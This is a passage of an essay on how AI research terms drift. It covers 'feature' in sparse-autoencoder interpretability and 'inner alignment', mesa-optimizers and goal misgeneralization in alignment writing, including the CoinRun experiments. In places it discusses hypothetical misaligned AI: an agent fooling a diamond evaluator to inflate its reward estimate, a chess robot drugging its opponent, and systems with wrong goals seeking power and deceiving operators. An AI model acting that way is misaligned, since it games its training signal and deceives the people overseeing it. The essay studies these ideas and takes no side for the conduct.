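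Even in a very simple network, the number of features can depend on which of these meanings we use. Suppose a network sorts twenty pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One number inside it is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and another is +1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The obvious count is two features, color and shape. It is also correct to count four, one for each kind of object, since each kind produces its own combination of the two numbers. We could even list twenty features, one for each picture, and describe everything the network does with these pictures.

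The descriptions differ in what they predict. If someone flips the color number, the network will label blue eggs as red eggs and blue cubes as red cubes. The two-feature description predicts both changes together, while the four-feature description treats them as unrelated. The twenty-feature description doesn't predict anything about a twenty-first picture. The two-feature description therefore best explains how this network works, but the four-feature description is more useful to a tester who wants to check every kind of object. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the network and still argue about how many features it has.

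### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Toy models with given features led to the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and only one number to store them in. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the difference:

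*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

If *h* is 1, only the first feature is present, and if it is −1, only the second is. The method fails when both are present, because they cancel and *h* is 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur in 1 in 10,000, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The readout has to treat positive and negative values differently, because a linear one never recovers more than half the variance.

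Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also suggests a way to untangle them, which is to look for directions in the space of activations instead of looking at neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by rewriting an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ from a large learned dictionary:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ. The first term is the error. The second penalizes the use of dictionary items, with a strength set by λ, so most of the amounts *f*ᵢ are zero for any given input. Afterwards, people or other language models label an item by looking at the texts that activate it.

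Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who wrote *Research Debt*, also worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The paper first uses "features" to mean the meaningful concepts that a network represents, and soon afterwards to mean the items in the SAE's dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million items, but 65% of them never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. About 22 million "features" had therefore shown no sign of representing a concept. The paper reports this openly, but someone who reads only the abstract, with its "up to 34 million features", could easily mistake the size of the dictionary for the number of concepts found in the model.

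### Different dictionaries for the same network

If SAEs found a network's real units, different SAEs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and fairly small language model. They compared the directions in a dictionary of 1,536 items with those in a dictionary of 768. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 items, 657 (43%) had a similarity below 0.7 with every item in the smaller dictionary.

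One of these items responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was missing something, since its error was 22% higher on inputs that activated this item than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher.

A bigger dictionary can list combinations of the network's features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an item for every combination and use just one at a time. Training penalizes each active item, so it favors the dictionary of nine. In the eggs and cubes example, an SAE with enough room might well learn four features although the network uses two.

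Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. The second SAE represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 items on average. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of an item's components picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

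The breakdown explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which left much of each item unexplained. A network could also have a separate unit for Einstein that happens to point in a similar direction to its unit for scientists. But together with the missing items, these results make it hard to believe that any one dictionary size lists the units the network actually uses.

The items an SAE learns can change even when its size doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, cites work by Paulo and Belrose on SAEs that have the same data and design and differ only in their random seed, which sets the random numbers used in training. Often fewer than half of the items recur from one seed to another. Common items with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot.

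Standard evaluations may not reveal the problem. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### A confusion of terms and a false hope

Some of the confusion was only about terminology. Leask and colleagues call a dictionary item a "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from a feature of the data. This is an easy and sensible fix, but their own glossary still defines "novel latents" as "features in a larger SAE".

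Because of this confusion, researchers wasted effort arguing when they didn't actually disagree. For example, GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle, and people have debated whether such cases show that nonlinear features exist. Two descriptions can both be correct, depending on what "feature" means. If a feature is any property that researchers can manipulate, the day of the week is one feature, represented as a position on a circle. If features are dictionary items, there may be seven, each represented linearly as a direction.

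The other problem was an assumption that critics call the strong feature hypothesis, and better terminology would not have fixed it. According to this hypothesis, everything a network computes breaks down into directions, each with a simple meaning that people can understand, so a large enough catalog of directions would describe the network completely. Few researchers defended it explicitly, but it underlay the hope of making AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking that none were dangerous.

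The SAE results are evidence against this hypothesis but don't refute it, because a network might have a unique set of units that SAEs are bad at finding. Another objection, which doesn't depend on SAEs, is that a catalog of simple concepts would miss important parts of some programs. A program may contain a counter that tracks how many times it has repeated a step. Nobody could label the counter by looking at the inputs that activate it, because it stands for nothing in the input. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, in which case no single place in the program stores the reason.

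Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that networks represent many interesting things as directions and that changing those directions often changes what a model does. This evidence was easy to mistake for evidence of the stronger claim because people used the word "feature" in both. The word's vagueness also made the stronger claim hard to test, since the claim's defenders could widen "feature" to include any structure someone found that wasn't a direction. Vagueness had also made internal covariate shift hard to test, until Santurkar and colleagues chose a way to measure it.

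### Would an early definition have helped?

Requiring an agreed definition of "feature" first would arguably have done harm. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) presents the history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a model for the field. Researchers started with a hypothesis about how networks represent features, confirmed it in a toy setting and then turned it into a practical tool. They did this without agreeing on what a feature was. The toy models didn't need a definition, because the experimenters supplied the features themselves.

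An early definition might also have been wrong. Researchers at first hoped that single neurons would be the units they were looking for. If they had defined a feature as whatever a neuron responds to, it would have been hard to state the idea of superposition, which is that features and neurons don't match up. Olah and Carter's tolerance for rough early ideas seems wise here.

But this only justifies leaving the concept open. Researchers didn't need to use one word for both the unknown units of the network and the known items in the dictionary, and they could easily have introduced a second. By 2024, when a single dictionary had 34 million items, the field was past its rough early stage and should have separated the two meanings.

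### The definitions of 2026

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that someone can recognize in different contexts. They define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that helps predict a concept and has a causal effect on it. They deliberately don't specify whether the structure is a direction, a circle or something else.

By this definition, a pattern that correlates with a concept is a feature only if changing it also changes what the model does. A dictionary item is therefore only a candidate feature until someone has intervened on it. The survey suggests tests, such as checking whether removing the item also removes the concept from the model's responses. It also warns that finding one direction that controls a model's refusals, for example, doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there.

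The definition doesn't settle how many features a network has. In the example of the eggs and cubes, "blue" and "blue egg" both predict the network's answers and affect them. Only the list of twenty seems to fail the definition, because an item tied to one picture can't recur in different contexts. The definition also doesn't set a threshold for how well a feature must predict or how large its effect must be.

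The survey isn't entirely consistent either. It allows for concepts that people can't understand, but then introduces features as representations of understandable concepts. Later it discusses "dead features", dictionary items that almost never activate, which can hardly satisfy that definition. The meaning of the field's name is just as unsettled. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the survey, and Sarah Wiegreffe found in 2024 that people use "mechanistic" in four ways: for research into causal mechanisms, for any research on a model's internals, for the work of one particular community and for interpretability in general.

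Barez and colleagues also provide a table of notation. Readers badly need it, because in their discussion of superposition *m* is the number of features and *d* is the number of dimensions, while the survey by Shi and colleagues reverses the two letters. Both surveys define their symbols clearly, but anyone who reads them together has to keep switching between the two conventions.

Shi and colleagues make the more practical suggestion of distinguishing six levels of claim about a "feature". At the lowest level, the activations contain some information about the feature. Higher up, researchers have recovered its direction, or have shown that changing it changes the model's behavior in the expected way. At the highest level, their account of the feature correctly predicts what the model will do in situations they didn't use to build that account. If researchers state the level of their claim,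 people who define "feature" differently can still understand the claim and show if it is wrong.

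## Alignment: the competing definitions of "inner alignment"

"Inner alignment" is a term from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Unlike "feature", which researchers started using before they had agreed what it meant, "inner alignment" had a written definition from the beginning. Even so, people were using it in several senses within eighteen months.

### The 2019 definitions

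*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) begins by defining an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer, since it doesn't search for ways to do so.

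Most trained networks may not search, but a network could learn to, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Training optimizes the base objective, such as the score in a game, while the network's search compares plans using the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, because training just keeps a network whose search happened to produce good scores.

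This gives two gaps to close:

what the programmers want ↔ base objective (outer alignment)

base objective ↔ mesa-objective (inner alignment)

Suppose an agent learns to walk through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent might skilfully walk to the red objects.

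Hubinger and colleagues were careful about terms, and wanted to replace the older "optimization daemons" partly because it made the systems sound too human. But they also summed up the danger as a system whose capabilities generalize to new situations while its objective doesn't. That summary and the example of the doors describe behavior and don't mention a search. A network that had only learned a habit of moving towards red things would behave the same way in the maze, but it would have no mesa-objective, so under the 2019 definition it couldn't have an inner alignment problem. Many readers remembered the behavior and applied the term "inner alignment" to any model that showed it, whether or not the model contained an optimizer.

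### The 2020 clarification

Evan Hubinger tried to settle the matter in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum. He kept the narrow meaning of inner alignment and named the problems around it, which he arranged as a chain of implications:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

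Each arrow means that solving the problems on the left is enough to solve the one on the right, though there may be other ways to solve it.

An agent is impact aligned if it does nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous. Its behavioral objective is the goal it appears to pursue, and it is intent aligned if an agent that pursued that goal perfectly would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it still pursues the goal well in unfamiliar situations, and objective robust if its behavioral objective still fits the base objective in those situations. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, but only a mesa-optimizer can be inner aligned.

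In the maze with blue doors, an agent that goes to the red objects lacks objective robustness. If it got there by searching for routes to red things, it also has an inner alignment problem. An agent that heads for the blue door but gets stuck on an unfamiliar obstacle lacks capability robustness.

Hubinger defined his terms carefully, but still had to correct one definition twice after short comments from readers. His post first called an agent intent aligned if its behavioral objective was "aligned with humans". A reader asked what that meant. A weak robot whose only goal is to win at chess may be harmless, but a stronger one with the same goal might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger replaced the phrase with a reference to outer alignment. But he had defined an objective as outer aligned if all models perfectly trained on it are intent aligned, so each definition now depended on the other.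 After a reader pointed this out, he rewrote the definition of intent alignment in terms of the best possible policy for the agent's objective.

Another reader still found the definitions confusing and asked for mathematical notation and a very simple toy model. The reader's test case was a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a catastrophic AI. The researcher seems to be intent aligned and the outcome is terrible, so according to the chain the researcher must lack capability robustness, but it is hard to say in what sense.

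Notation might have exposed other problems sooner. For example, the behavioral objective is meant to be what a perfect observer would infer from the agent's behavior, but that depends on whether the observer assumes the agent can make mistakes. If the observer assumes it never does, then an agent that keeps walking into a wall must want to walk into the wall. Every agent then pursues its own behavioral objective perfectly, which makes every agent trivially capability robust. If the observer allows for mistakes, the definition also has to specify what counts as a mistake.

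The definition of outer alignment also covers any model that gives the best answer to every input it actually receives, which a model could do by memorizing the answers. If memorizers are never intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a later post, calls Hubinger's scheme clever but considers basing intent alignment on the mesa-objective instead. That would require yet another term, "inner robustness".

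### Three verdicts on one maze

Rohin Shah and John Wentworth, two other alignment researchers, defined inner alignment differently from Hubinger, whose definition is about the objective inside a mesa-optimizer. Shah defines it by behavior, so inner alignment fails when circumstances change and the agent acts as though it were pursuing some other, harmful objective. Under Wentworth's definition, inner alignment can fail only if training stopped short of the best possible model for its data. If training found that model, he attributes any later failure to outer alignment or to a separate problem of robustness.

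An entry in a student distillation contest compared the three definitions using another maze example. An agent has to find the exit, which has a green cell immediately to its left in every training maze. Some mazes also have green cells elsewhere. The agent learns to find a green cell, step to the right and, if it isn't out, look for another. The table shows whether each definition counts the result as an inner alignment failure in four situations. The agent is a mesa-optimizer in the first three.

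| Situation | Hubinger | Shah | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new mazes also have a green cell beside the exit | No | No | No |
| Some new mazes have no green cell there, so the agent searches forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some training mazes had no green cell there either, but the developers stopped training early | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Some new mazes have no green cell there, and the agent follows a fixed rule without any internal search | No | Yes | No |

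Watching the agent isn't enough to apply Hubinger's definition, because the second and last rows describe the same behavior. The agent in the example is a mesa-optimizer only by stipulation, and "find a green cell, step right and try again" sounds more like a fixed rule.

Wentworth can classify the same agent differently depending on its training data. The agents in the second and third rows could have identical weights and fail in identical mazes, differing only in whether training included mazes of that kind. Similarly, he counts masturbation as an inner alignment failure because it was possible when evolution shaped human desires, but he doesn't count the use of contraception, which wasn't available then. Richard Ngo objected that in most of the dangerous scenarios an AI gains options it never had in training, so a definition tied to the training data may miss what matters most. Wentworth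 replied that an objective has no clear meaning apart from some set of situations, just as nobody can say what the maze agent's objective would be on a chessboard.

The three definitions have different uses. Developers can use Wentworth's to work out whether they need different mazes or just more training. Hubinger's gives them a reason to look inside the network, and Shah's gives them a reason to test it in unfamiliar mazes. I see no contradiction between these uses, and it would have been better to give each definition its own name.

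### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted to demonstrate the behavior without settling the argument. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and found agents that remained competent in new conditions but pursued the wrong goal. They first called this "objective robustness failure", then adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. They said that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

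The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents did much better at going for the coin.

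An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding enemies and lava. Shah and colleagues also replicated the failure, and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

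The agent's goal could also be described as "reach the wall" instead of "run right", because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through, and it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, a second component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The coin had no discernible effect on those values. One part of the system behaved as if the goal were to go right and another as if it were to reach the wall, so anyone stating a single objective for the agent would have to choose between them.

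A later version of the paper also supplied a definition in mathematical notation and a toy model, as the reader of Hubinger's post had wanted. Let τ be the path an agent takes. The definition compares two explanations of it:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward *R*, averaged over the possible rewards. The second is the path's probability if a fixed rule *d* turns what the agent sees directly into moves. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

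Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. The calculation gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route about 7%. This settles what the term means in a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments and depends on which goals seemed plausible in advance. For CoinRun, the researchers still had to propose a goal that fitted the behavior.

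The term "goal misgeneralization" didn't replace "inner alignment". *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, uses both, describing inner alignment as the problem of getting a model to pursue the intended objective instead of a proxy, even when the reward is perfect, and goal misgeneralization as the way this problem shows up. In its next paragraph, on mesa-optimization, inner alignment concerns whether the mesa-objective matches the intended objective, whereas the 2019 definition compared the mesa-objective with the base objective. The intended and base objectives are the same if the reward is perfect, but otherwise the survey's second description mixes the inner problem with the outer one. The survey also classifies mesa-optimization under goal misgeneralization, although Langosco and colleagues had separated them.

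### Was the distinction worth clarifying?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that splitting alignment into inner and outer problems is a mistake. He thinks the split commits researchers to the bad plan of writing an objective that captures what people want and then training an AI to care only about that objective. If he is right, refining the definitions of inner and outer alignment is a waste of time.

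Suppose developers want diamonds, and their training objective is an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An AI that fully adopted this objective would value diamonds only as a way to get high estimates, and it would fool the evaluator if that raised the estimate. So the better the developers solved inner alignment, the harder the evaluator would have to be to fool.

Turner thinks they don't need such an objective. He compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by rewarding it for lifting its front paws, without wanting that to become the dog's goal. People don't simply pursue their brains' reward signals either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't doing it for the reward. If alignment is split into outer and inner, Turner says,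 human values count as inner alignment failures, so anyone who tries to eliminate such failures is ruling out the only known way of producing those values.

I find the point about the chisel more convincing than his conclusion from it. Human learning has produced cruel people as well as kind ones, and developers would need to know how to train an AI that resembles the kind ones. One reader agreed that the objective doesn't determine what an AI will value, but thought this made alignment harder, because developers have less control than they supposed. Developers would also still have to find out what the trained model values, which is close to the question "inner alignment" was meant to raise.

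Other defenders think the split is an excellent starting point for finding problems with a proposal, as long as nobody expects to solve each half separately. Turner himself accepts that in a game like chess, where a win is clear and can be checked, it is fine to reward the result and leave the rest to training.

Hubinger has conceded part of the objection. Turner quotes him describing "our biggest mistake" in the terminology as presuming that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and train a model to optimize it. Hubinger said this became clear when he restated the two terms as "training stories", accounts of what model the developers want and why training should produce it. Clarifying the framing therefore helped expose a hidden assumption that would have been harder to criticize in a vaguer version. That is a good reply to the charge of wasted effort, at least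 for this attempt.

The posts about terminology show that capable people spent time on definitions and that one round wasn't enough. They don't measure how much research the confusion delayed. Measuring that would require knowing what the same people would have done with better terms, which nobody has shown. At least some research continued, since Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments while the argument was still going on.

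### McDermott's test

Turner also objects to some of the field's words, including "reward" and "goal", because they can make a conclusion seem obvious before anyone has argued for it. "Reward" sounds like something the AI wants, but it is a number the training algorithm uses to update the weights, and the network may never receive it as an input. A model could still learn to seek reward, though the name isn't evidence that it will.

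Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. A researcher who does this has assumed what he needs to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested that he call the main loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding, or else use a name that described what the code did, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes its title from McDermott's phrase for such names, and notes that Melanie Mitchell has since revived the phrase in her list of fallacies about AI. Lipton and Steinhardt make much the same complaint about suggestive definitions.

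"Mesa-optimizer" passes this test fairly well. If we call the network a G0034, we can still say that it searches through plans and scores them, and someone could look inside the network to check. Turner is suspicious of "mesa-objective", though.

"Goal misgeneralization" does less well. The CoinRun result is still clear and interesting without the word "goal". The agent kept running to the right even when the experimenters had moved the coin. But Langosco and colleagues also warn that systems pursuing the wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators. This requires a goal in a much stronger sense, one that a system can plan for and protect. The warning may be correct, but an agent that runs to the right is little evidence for it, and using "goal" in both senses makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

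McDermott thought descriptive names were liberating in ordinary programming, where the programmer already knew how to achieve the purpose each name described. He thought they became dangerous when nobody knew how. Turner likewise grants that some of the words he distrusts are useful and that researchers need some of them to communicate, but he advises replacing them at least in private thought. A paper full of names like G0034 would be miserable to read, so the test makes most sense as an occasional check on an argument that relies heavily on one word.
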